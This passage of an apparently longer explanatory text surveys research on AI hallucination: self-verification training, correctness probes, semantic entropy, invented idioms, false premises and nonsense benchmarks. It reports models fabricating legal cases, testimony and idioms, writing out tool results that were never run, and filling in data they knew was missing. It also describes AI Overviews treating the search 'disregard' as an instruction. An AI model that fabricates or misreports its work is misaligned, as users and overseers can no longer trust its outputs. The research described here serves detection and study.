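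Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to check themselves. They call the method VeriFY, and they built its training examples in five steps:

1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A stronger model writes a related question that probes the answer, for example by rephrasing the original or asking about something the answer implies.
3. The first model answers the probing question without seeing its earlier answer.
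4. It answers the original question again, this time with the probing question and its answer in view.
5. A judge model decides whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with an answer. If they don't, it ends with an abstention.

They then trained the first model on these examples. Some contained false answers, so the researchers left the false parts out of the training penalty. The model could then learn how to respond to a false answer without learning to produce it.

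The next table gives results on trivia questions kept out of training. It includes a simpler method that trains a model to decline the questions it previously got wrong.

| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| | Trained to decline | 64% | 7% | 29% |
| | VeriFY | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 67% | 32% | 1% |
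| | Trained to decline | 53% | 8% | 39% |
| | VeriFY | 61% | 10% | 29% |

With VeriFY, Gemma gave less than half as many wrong answers and lost only about three correct answers per 100 questions. Training Gemma simply to decline removed slightly more errors, but it lost 13 correct answers per 100. Llama-3.1-8B improved less, with wrong answers falling from 15% to 10%. The paper's summary reports reductions of 9.7% to 53.3% across models, though a few reductions on this test are larger.

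This is good evidence that a model can learn to notice when its answer is shaky, but weaker evidence about errors that the model repeats consistently. The researchers kept an example only if the first answer was correct and the second agreed with it, or if the first was wrong and the second disagreed. They discarded cases in which the first answer was wrong and the second agreed, so the training never showed the model how to handle them. After training, the model also writes the whole check in a single text that already contains its first answer. VeriFY therefore makes abstention more accurate without giving the model an independent source.

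### Four ways to check a citation

Someone who doubts a case like *Varghese* could ask again in the same conversation, ask the same model in a new one, ask a different model, or look the case up.

| Check | What it shares with the first answer | Independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | The model and its earlier claim | No |
| Fresh conversation | The model | No |
| Different model | Much of the training text, and similar training methods | Partly |
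| Court records | Nothing | Yes |

A fresh conversation removes the model's earlier claim from its input. Asking which court decided *Varghese* and why is a better check than asking whether 925 F.3d 1339 is real. If the model names a different court this time, it was probably guessing, but matching answers don't prove that the case exists. VeriFY uses the same idea when it hides the first answer during the third step.

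A different model has its own probabilities, so it may not repeat the first model's guess. ChatGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout invented three different titles for Kalai's dissertation, and comparing them would have shown that at least two were wrong. A second model is therefore useful for finding doubtful answers. But models that learned from similar text can share a misconception, so their agreement is weak evidence that a case exists.

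Search can make either model's answer more reliable, but the independent evidence is then the page the search finds. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those tools are now old, and current ones may well do better, but a user who opens the case doesn't need to know how reliable they are.

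CourtListener, a free site run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, lets users look up a case by its citation. A related tool checks all the citations in a brief against a database of more than 18 million citations and flags any it can't find. The user still has to compare the case names. For example, the citation ChatGPT gave for *Holliday*, 738 F.2d 1153, belongs to a real case called *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*.

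Finding the right case doesn't show that it supports the argument. The *Varghese* text also cited real decisions with correct names and page numbers, some of which were irrelevant to the point. One, *In re Rimstat*, is about penalties for lawyers' misconduct. Hicks recommends reading the cited case carefully to catch this kind of error, and using a citator to catch outdated law. A citator is a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision.

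Fabrications can also involve more than case law. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal that contained police testimony ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The lawyer needed to compare the testimony with the trial record, because looking up every case in the appeal would not have exposed it as false.

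## Known and unknown names: what a model registers about its own knowledge

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, responds differently to names it recognises and names it does not. When researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. Some critics hold that a language model has no access to truth at all, but if nothing inside the model were linked to truth, it would answer as readily about a stranger as about a celebrity.

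### How Claude declines to answer

Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produced both replies, in the same study that examined how it adds 36 and 59. They worked with "features", patterns of internal activity that tend to go with one recognisable concept, such as Texas or a rhyming word. They built a more readable stand-in for the model from 30 million features and followed how these raised or lowered one another's activity for a given question. They then tested their findings on the real model by turning features up or down.

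Without the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant, Claude continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Pretraining rewards this, since a sport is the likely continuation. With the formatting, features related to sport still pushed towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. These become active for any question put to the assistant, so the model declines by default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them further. Michael Jordan's name activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model names his sport.

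Suppose, with invented numbers, that an apology starts with 10 points by default, an unfamiliar name adds 3 to it, the sport features give an answer 6, and the model produces whichever scores higher. For Batkin, the apology scores 13 and the answer 6, so the model apologizes. Jordan's name takes 12 points off the apology, leaving it at -2, so the model answers. But a half-familiar name that takes off only 5 points leaves the apology at 5, so the model still answers, whether or not it has learned the fact in question.

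The researchers' interventions mostly fit this account:

| Question | Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | "Known answer" features up | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | "Known answer" features down | Sometimes replies with a word like "Underspecified" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | "Unknown name" features up | Not enough to make it decline |
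| Name a paper by Josh Batson | "Known answer" features up | Fabricates instead of declining |

The failure in the "unknown name" row matters, and so does the fact that the researchers had to activate the features much more strongly than the original questions did. They conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the questions they try, and they chose to publish the successes.

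Earlier work supports the main finding, though. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified internal directions for known and unknown names and used them to make a chat model refuse questions about people it knew or hallucinate about people it didn't know. The unknown-name direction also weakened the parts of the model that retrieve facts about a subject.

### A familiar name with a missing fact

The researchers also asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, Claude replied that it could not confidently name one.

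Several of the "known answer" features that Jordan's name had activated were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers weakened them enough, Claude declined to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls this kind of error a "misfire", which can happen when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That description is a little too narrow for Karpathy, because the model evidently had his field right. It lacked a link between him and a particular paper, but the familiar name was enough to let it answer anyway.

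The same thing may happen with topics. In the AA-Omniscience results from autumn 2026, when Claude Opus 5.5 didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time. The benchmark's questions come from familiar fields, where a mechanism that responds to familiarity would allow many guesses. But nobody has published a trace of those answers, and Opus 5.5 may work differently from a small model from 2024.

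### Reading a model's activity with a probe

Tracing a single answer takes hours, so researchers who want to study thousands of answers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They ask the model many questions, mark the answers against a key, and record the numbers that one layer produces for each answer. Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, produces 2,304 numbers per token at each layer. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights until correct answers tend to get higher totals than wrong ones.

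A probe that used two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1, would give an answer with activity of 0.8 and 0.3 a score of 1.3 and one with 0.2 and 0.6 a score of −0.2, so it would rate the first answer as more likely to be correct. Researchers usually score probes on the scale that Phalod used for self-checking, where guessing gives 0.5 and ranking every correct answer above every wrong one gives 1.

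A high score can be misleading, because the probe may have learned a shortcut. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, a probe can do well by detecting length. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), Bhandari, M R and colleagues removed such shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to tell whether that word was right. For the capital of Australia, the added word is right in "Canberra, True" and "Sydney, False" but wrong in "Canberra, False" and "Sydney, True". Right and wrong answers each appear equally often with each word, so neither the answer's length nor the added word helps by itself.

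They trained all their probes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and then tried them on two other sets without further training.

| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| | Balanced | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3b | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| | Balanced | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-3b | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
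| | Balanced | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probes did better on the questions they were trained on and worse on new ones, as we would expect if they relied on shortcuts. The balanced probes beat chance everywhere, so these models carry some signal related to correctness that works across sets of questions. The signal is modest, since a probe scoring 0.65 still ranks the wrong answer higher in about a third of pairs. The two kinds of probe also read the activity at different tokens, so balancing may not explain the whole difference.

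A probe can use the model's activity to predict errors before the model has written anything. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026), Jafar, Ghani and colleagues used such a probe to predict which of Gemma-3-4B's answers would be wrong. On unfamiliar question sets, the probe's score fell from 0.624 to 0.558 for medical questions and from 0.759 to 0.709 for questions about a supplied passage. Training on several sets at once and keeping only 250 of the 2,560 numbers that represent the activity raised the scores on unfamiliar sets to 0.689 and 0.807. But 250 numbers picked at random did nearly as well, at 0.677 and 0.788, so most of the gain came from giving the probe less to overfit and little from finding the numbers that hold the signal.

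Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, needed only fifty questions with known answers. They took the average difference in the model's activity between right and wrong answers as a direction, then scored new answers by how far along it they lay. This method scored 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the model's own probabilities. The direction for science questions was almost unrelated to the one for common misconceptions, and it did not work on questions about those misconceptions. The paper has since appeared under a much more sceptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its original claims deserve little weight.

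### Errors that look like knowledge

The Karpathy answer suggests that a probe might detect familiarity rather than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by separating two kinds of false answer. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", which has no connection to her. A model that completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago" is drawing on a strong, real association, but the answer is still false because Obama was born in Honolulu.

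The paper contrasts this with "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago", which it wrongly gives as a true statement. Obama went to university in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, but he taught law in Chicago, and a strong association like this can mislead people too.

The researchers gave 12,293 incomplete sentences of this kind to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. To sort the false answers, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the sentence and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. A false answer counted as "associated" with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

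They then tried several ways of telling each kind of error from correct answers. These are the results for LLaMA:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

A subject's monthly Wikipedia page views (the Wikipedia row) come from outside the model, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. Both mostly reflect whether the model had much to learn from. For associated errors, page views and the model's own probabilities are no better than guessing, and the probes do only modestly better.

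This result follows partly from the researchers' decision to define associated errors by their reliance on the subject's name. They acknowledge this, and report that associated errors also behaved like correct answers when they disturbed parts of the model that played no role in sorting the errors. The study covers only short factual completions by two older models.

Associated errors, which are hard to detect, are also more common for popular subjects, where people might least expect errors. For the least-read subjects, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular subjects, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so associated errors made up nearly three in ten of the errors.

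Training a model to decline questions has the same difficulty. When the researchers trained LLaMA to decline questions that led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of the questions that led to such errors.

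### Correct answers and endorsed answers

A probe trained on correct and wrong answers may also end up detecting whether the model would endorse an answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. The two are hard to tell apart on ordinary questions. In an invented set of 100 answers, 60 are correct, and the model endorses 55 of those and 5 of the 40 wrong ones. A probe that detected only endorsement would classify 90 answers correctly, and its ten mistakes would be the answers the model misjudged.

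Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied those conflicts. In one example, a model answers 197 for 14 × 14 instead of 196, then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86 when asked whether it was right. Lu sampled eight answers per question from four models and, where a question had produced both right and wrong answers, paired one of each. Each model then judged its own answers in a separate step, and Lu dropped pairs in which either judgement was uncertain. The probes read the model's activity at the end of the answer, before it had seen the request for a judgement.

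Lu used only correctness labels to find a direction, from either mathematics problems or questions about film actors, and tested it on conflicts from the other subject. In all eight tests, the direction usually scored wrong answers that the model had endorsed above correct answers that it had rejected, 57% to 87% of the time. A direction that tracked correctness would have scored the correct answers higher.

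Lu then separated a direction for the model's judgement from one for correctness. On conflicts from the other subject, the judgement direction still worked, scoring from 0.57 to 0.93, but the correctness direction did worse than guessing, scoring from 0.17 to 0.44. Answer length and the probability of the answer did not explain the difference.

This is strong evidence that a probe can be trained on truth and still follow the model's opinion. It does not show how often that matters, because Lu selected the conflicts and the models had at most 14 billion parameters. The study also tested only simple directions, whereas Bhandari and colleagues got their best results from more flexible probes. But the balancing Bhandari and colleagues used does not rule out Lu's explanation, because a probe that checks whether "True" agrees with the model's own view of an answer would also pass their test whenever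 that view is right.

### What a model's own activity adds

If probes mainly detect easy questions and popular subjects, one model's activity should predict another model's mistakes. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave two models the same question and trained a separate probe on each model's activity to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. On ordinary test sets, the probe trained on the second model's activity usually did about as well as the one trained on the first's.

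But this comparison is hard to interpret because both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. A probe that could predict Llama's success would therefore also predict Qwen's well. To address this, the researchers looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. For every pair of models they tested, probes using a model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but no advantage on mathematics.

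The factual advantage grew from the early and middle layers onwards, which fits the idea that a model registers whether it has retrieved something from its own memory. The advantage is small, but it is evidence against the strongest form of the sceptical claim. Song, Hu and Mahowald found no such advantage when they tested models' knowledge of grammar, so it may be limited to certain kinds of knowledge.

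### Measuring the spread of answers

Users of a commercial assistant can't usually see its internal activity, but they can ask it the same question several times. The last section recommended asking about the *Varghese* case again in a fresh conversation because a guess is likely to change. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a measure based on this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

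Their method samples ten answers to one question and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" would go in the same group as replies to a question about France's capital, although the words differ. In the simpler version of the method, the share of answers in each group, p, then goes into the formula

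semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

The sum covers all the groups, and the result is in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If ten answers split into groups of 4, 3 and 3, the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09 nats. If all ten answers have the same meaning, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 is 0.

| Ten invented answers | Semantic entropy (nats) | Most common answer true? |
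|---|---|---|
| Canberra 10 times | 0 | Yes |
| Canberra 9 times, Sydney once | 0.33 | Yes |
| Three birthdays, given 4, 3 and 3 times | 1.09 | No |
| Ten different birthdays | 2.30 | No most common answer |
| Sydney 10 times | 0 | No |

The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, so the method would have flagged them. It would not have flagged the ten answers of "Sydney", because ten identical answers have zero entropy, whether they are "Sydney" or "Canberra".

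The sampling temperature has to be high enough for answers to vary. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1. At temperature zero, even a guess would hardly vary, so the entropy would be close to zero whether or not the model knew the answer.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored an average of 0.790 at separating right answers from wrong ones. A measure based only on word probabilities, not meaning, scored 0.691, a probe scored 0.687, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. The tests used LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models, which are now old, and the researchers noticed that asking the model worked better with larger models.

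For longer texts, they split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 separate claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They treated a claim as suspect if the new answers disagreed with it or with one another. This again worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

Deciding which answers mean the same thing can be difficult. In one of the paper's examples, some answers about the launch of a television service gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely confabulation.

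The "Sydney" row shows the more serious limitation. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random draw. For example, a model may name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar acknowledged that "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that". Cheang and colleagues later found that methods that compare repeated answers also struggle with associated errors. A model with a strong link between Obama and Chicago is likely to repeat the same wrong birthplace.

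### An internal signal and a check against the world

These experiments show that the claim that language models have no access to truth is too strong. Claude's "can't answer" features, the balanced probes and the spread of repeated answers all separate true from false better than chance. Each measures something about the model that correlates with truth, such as whether a name is familiar, whether the model endorses an answer, or whether it keeps giving the same one.

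A developer can use these signals to decide whether an answer stands, which is one part of verification. For example, a system could withhold any answer with a semantic entropy above 0.5, or run a search whenever a probe gives a low score. The other part of verification is comparing the answer with something independent of the process that produced it, and here both the answer and the signal come from the model. Researchers train a probe on examples labeled with an outside answer key, but the probe has no key for a new question.

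If Australia moved its capital to Melbourne tomorrow, the model's learned numbers would stay the same, so "Canberra" would activate the same features and get the same score from a probe. Ten samples would still agree, with an entropy of zero. The answer would be false even though none of these signals had changed, and the model would need a source written after the move, such as a current government page, to correct it.

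## Made-up idioms and unsupported premises: questions a model should have challenged

In April 2025 people found that Google would explain sayings that did not exist. They searched for an invented phrase with the word "meaning" added, and AI Overviews, the summary that a version of Gemini writes above the search results, gave an explanation. The best-known phrase was "You can't lick a badger twice". Tangermann's *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice* quotes Google's answer, which described the phrase as an idiom meaning that you can't trick the same person a second time.

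The badger saying had no meaning for a model to learn because nobody had used it, so the best reply would have challenged the premise that it was a real saying. A question about Adam Kalai's birthday is different because it has a correct answer, even if DeepSeek-V3 never learned it.

### What Google made up

Google's explanation works well as an account of what the phrase might mean. "Lick" is an old word for "defeat", and many real proverbs warn against trying the same trick again. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* says the explanation sounds logical and that the error was assuming the saying was real. Orland (2025), in *Google search's made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained*, offers a "partial defense" of some of the answers.

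Google stated what the idiom means, but an idiom's meaning is a fact about how people use it. "Kick the bucket" means to die, which nobody could work out from the words. A sensible reading of an unfamiliar saying is therefore a guess, even when the saying is real. Nobody used the badger phrase, so Google's well-written explanation was fabricated. Google sometimes fabricated a history too. In *Hallucinated proverbs*, the linguist Arnold Zwicky (2025) quotes a WIRED article which found that the feature would also explain how a made-up phrase "was derived". WIRED's example was "a loose dog won't surf", which Google called a playful way of saying that something was unlikely to happen.

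Training text probably encourages this. A page that gives a saying followed by "meaning" nearly always goes on to explain it, and hardly anyone publishes a page saying that a phrase is not a real saying. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport because it did not recognise the name, but an invented proverb uses familiar words in a familiar pattern, so a similar mechanism may not make a model decline to explain it. This is a guess, because nobody outside Google can trace what its model did.

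Models also produce false idioms of their own. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) reports that models asked for Persian idioms sometimes changed one word of a well-known one, which changed its meaning. The paper then introduces a test of whether models can tell real idioms from fakes. Some of the fakes alter a word or reverse the sense of a real idiom. Others copy only the structure of a proverb, or place a famous figure from Persian culture in an event that never happened.

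### An invented price of $3

Linguists call what a question takes for granted its presupposition. Asking what an idiom means presupposes that the phrase is an idiom. Presuppositions are hard to check from memory, but when the user supplies a text, the model only has to compare the question with it. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) tested whether models make this comparison.

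Madiraju, of Google, took school arithmetic problems and added an invented premise, which the problem didn't support, to the question at the end of each. Some premises supplied a number to calculate with, such as a price, and others supplied a detail irrelevant to the calculation, such as a person's birthplace. Each premise was about either a person in the problem or someone not in it, which gave four combinations of 150 items each.

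Four models answered every version. Two were Google's Gemma models and two were Alibaba's Qwen models, and they ranged from 2 billion to 26 billion parameters. A response counted as "flagged" if it stated that the information given was not enough for an answer, and as "committed" if it gave an answer anyway. These are the results for premises about a person in the problem:

| Model | Flagged, useless premise | Flagged, usable premise | Committed, useless premise | Committed, usable premise |
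|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

Across both kinds of person, flagging fell by 8 to 30 percentage points when the premise was usable, and the share of committed responses rose by 9 to 37 points. All 16 comparisons were statistically significant. The drop in flagging was smaller in the larger model of each family, but it occurred in every model. A response could count as both flagged and committed. With usable premises, Gemma-4-26B's two shares add up to 127% before rounding, so in more than a quarter of cases it stated that it could not answer and then answered.

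One problem, about someone called Jones, included no price. When given the premise that Jones was born in Ohio, the model wrote that "there is no financial information provided in the problem" and gave no total. When given the premise that Jones sells each item for $3, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered 42.

Accepting the premise isn't obviously a mistake. People often accept a premise to get on with a conversation, and a pupil whose teacher said "given that Jones sells them for $3" would answer $42 too. Madiraju concedes this and points out that nobody had told the models to reject premises. The invented premises were unsupported, but nothing in the problem made them false. The experiment therefore shows only that these models were less likely to object that information was missing once the question supplied a figure they could use, which is a narrower finding than its title suggests. They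 still flagged 47% to 84% of those items. Accepting such a figure is harmless when the user is entitled to set the terms, but riskier when the figure comes from a web page or another program.

Madiraju found the same pattern by asking about a fact missing from a passage and then asserting it. When asked how many settlements the Normans controlled, a model replied that the passage did not give the number. When told that they controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants each, it calculated a total of 4,800. On similar passages, Gemma-4-E2B flagged the missing information for 94.7% of the direct questions but only 52.7% of the assertions. The Qwen models tested flagged nearly everything in both versions, so the evidence for this pattern comes from one model.

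Ordinary cooperation can't explain some of the other behaviour. Models sometimes introduced the user's invention with "The passage states", but they didn't need to misquote the passage to reason from an assumption.

In another experiment, Madiraju either deleted a number from Gemma-4-E2B's written reasoning or replaced it with a wrong one. When the change came late in the reasoning, the model reached the correct answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion and 34.5% after a replacement. When it came early, the figures were 41.6% and 18.6%. The model flagged the wrong numbers only 34% of the time, although it could have checked them against the problem. This is better evidence of a failure to check than the $3 is, but it comes from one very small model. Jia and Mu's larger Gemma-2-9B usually recovered from a planted wrong step.

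Madiraju scored the responses by searching for set phrases and checked only 40 by hand. That check exposed a flaw in the rule for committed answers, and correcting it made the effect larger. A sample of 40 is too small to rule out other flaws.

### Models as judges, and a remedy that failed

Developers often use one model to grade another's work, so Madiraju also gave the four models worked solutions and asked whether each answer followed. Some solutions lacked a necessary step, and others contained an invented fact.

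| Judge | Rejected intact solutions | Rejected solutions with a step missing | Rejected solutions with an invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

Madiraju predicted that judges would be more lenient towards inventions than towards gaps. The three smaller models showed no difference, and Qwen2.5-3B replied "VALID" to 148 of 150 items, so it was hardly judging. The largest model contradicted the prediction by catching inventions about six times as often as gaps. A judge can see an inserted fact on the page, but has to work through the solution again to find a gap. Passing a solution with a gap may also be fair, because the answer can still follow if the reader can fill in the skipped step.

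As a remedy, Madiraju then prompted Gemma-4-E2B to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before replying. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the model correctly rejected only 5% of questions that contradicted themselves, down from 30%. One prompt on one small model can't show that such instructions fail in general, but *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) also reports that weak checking of presuppositions makes ordinary question answering worse.

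Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions rest on a false premise, and a model challenges 80% of those and 5% of the sound ones. It then raises 40 justified objections and about 48 unjustified ones. A user who gets more unjustified objections than justified ones will probably stop reading them.

Small models vary a great deal in how readily they accept a false premise. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices with 110 questions that contained a false premise, such as a request for a property of something that does not exist. The model invented an answer to 69.1% of them, while comparable small models did so for roughly 7% to 26%. It rarely made the opposite error, refusing only 0.7% of 150 sound questions.

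### How leading models handle nonsense

The best-known test of larger models is BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev. Its second version has 100 senseless questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics, written in real technical terms. An invented example in the same spirit is "By how many basis points should we raise the viscosity of our tenancy agreement?" Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, a partial challenge or acceptance, and they agree about 80% of the time. Gostev's write-up for Arena, a site that ranks AI models, gives these shares of clear pushback in spring 2026:

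| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

Larger models do better on average, but size explains only part of the differences. DeepSeek V3.2 is larger than Qwen 3.5 but scored far lower. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted nonsense questions at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025.

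More reasoning often didn't help models reject nonsense, and in several model families it made them worse at it. It seems plausible, as Gostev suggests, that training for reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra effort to build an answer. Spelling out "DEEPSEEK" helped DeepSeek-R1 because that question had an answer, but no amount of reasoning can find the viscosity of a tenancy agreement, because agreements don't have viscosity.

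The ranking depends heavily on what counts as success. In a 2026 talk at the AI Engineer conference, Gostev grouped partial challenges with acceptance because the model goes along with the question in both cases. On the project's page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, the results for GPT-5.5's chat version split into 34 clear rejections, 39 partial challenges and 27 acceptances. If any warning that something is wrong counts as success, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 73% of the time. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique, argues that the benchmark therefore confuses detecting nonsense with refusing in a particular style, and the GPT-5.5 figures support this.

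The critique's statistical argument is weaker. It reports correlations above 0.95 between a model's score and how often the model agrees with a top scorer. But if the top scorer rejects 91 of 100 questions, a model that rejects more questions will nearly always agree with it more often.

A bigger weakness is that every question in the benchmark is nonsense, so a program that rejected everything would score 100%. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* avoided this problem by including sound questions. Scores also depend on which nonsense questions are used. GPT-5.5 clearly rejected only 8 (15%) of the 55 general questions in the benchmark's first version.

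Plausible premises may be harder to catch than absurd ones. According to the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) summarised in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also gave its models tasks that needed tools they did not have, such as running code or reading a file. Mythos Preview avoided making something up in 84.8% of these cases, usually by stating that it lacked the tool, while Opus 4.6 did so in only 26%. Earlier models often wrote out false results as though a program had run.

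GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 all came out later, so we don't know how much better or worse they would score. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* reports a narrower test from September 2026 that includes somewhat newer models. Sixteen models had to extract details from web pages that lacked them but contained a tempting substitute, such as an old price instead of the current one. Like the $3 in Madiraju's problem, the old price gave the models something to use. On average, they filled in 70.7% of the missing details. With added instructions not to guess and to leave a field empty if its value wasn't on the page, they filled in 20.2%.

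| Model | Missing details filled in, no warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

The company ran each test only once, but the drop is too large to be noise. Many of these models could detect that the value was missing and filled in the field anyway unless the prompt forbade it. Although a missing detail is not quite the same as a false premise, this supports Madiraju's caution about what models do when nobody asks them to check.

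### Search phrases taken as remarks

In 2026, AI Overviews also responded to some ordinary searches as if they were instructions. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) reports that in May, people who searched for "disregard" got "Understood. Message disregarded" above the dictionary definition. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) found similar trouble with "remember", "start", "finished", "ignore" and "forget". Google said the feature was "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and promised a fix.

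The next month a Reddit user searched for "you mean a lot to me", expecting to read about the phrase, and Google answered that "the feeling is mutual". Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, searched for the same phrase and similar endearments. Some answers explained the phrase, and others were affectionate replies.

These replies are readable, and checking them against an encyclopedia would not reveal what is wrong. They fail the check for meaning because the searcher wanted a definition. "Disregard" on its own is probably an instruction in a chat, but in a search box it is probably a word to look up. The model has to infer the difference from whatever else the system puts in its input. A person at a library desk would rarely make this mistake. Android Authority found that adding "definition" to the search did not help either, even though the searcher had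 then stated what they wanted.

By October 2026, AI Overviews sometimes questioned what people typed. In *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, the search journalist Barry Schwartz (2026) shows a reply that treats a search as a "message" and suggests it might be "a typo or random keyboard input". Schwartz reports that AI Overviews often appear when Google can't match a search to specific pages, or treats it as a typo. A lack of matching pages is useful evidence from outside the model that a phrase is not a saying, though a rare surname or a part number may have no matches either. This evidence is no longer available for the badger phrase, because a search for it now finds news articles about Google's mistake.

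## The octopus argument: whether text alone can give a model meaning

When Google treated a search for "disregard" as an instruction, it identified the word correctly but misinterpreted what the searcher wanted. Some linguists hold that a program trained only on text can never learn what people mean by their words, because the text doesn't contain that meaning. The best-known argument for this view is a thought experiment about an octopus.

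### The octopus and the bear

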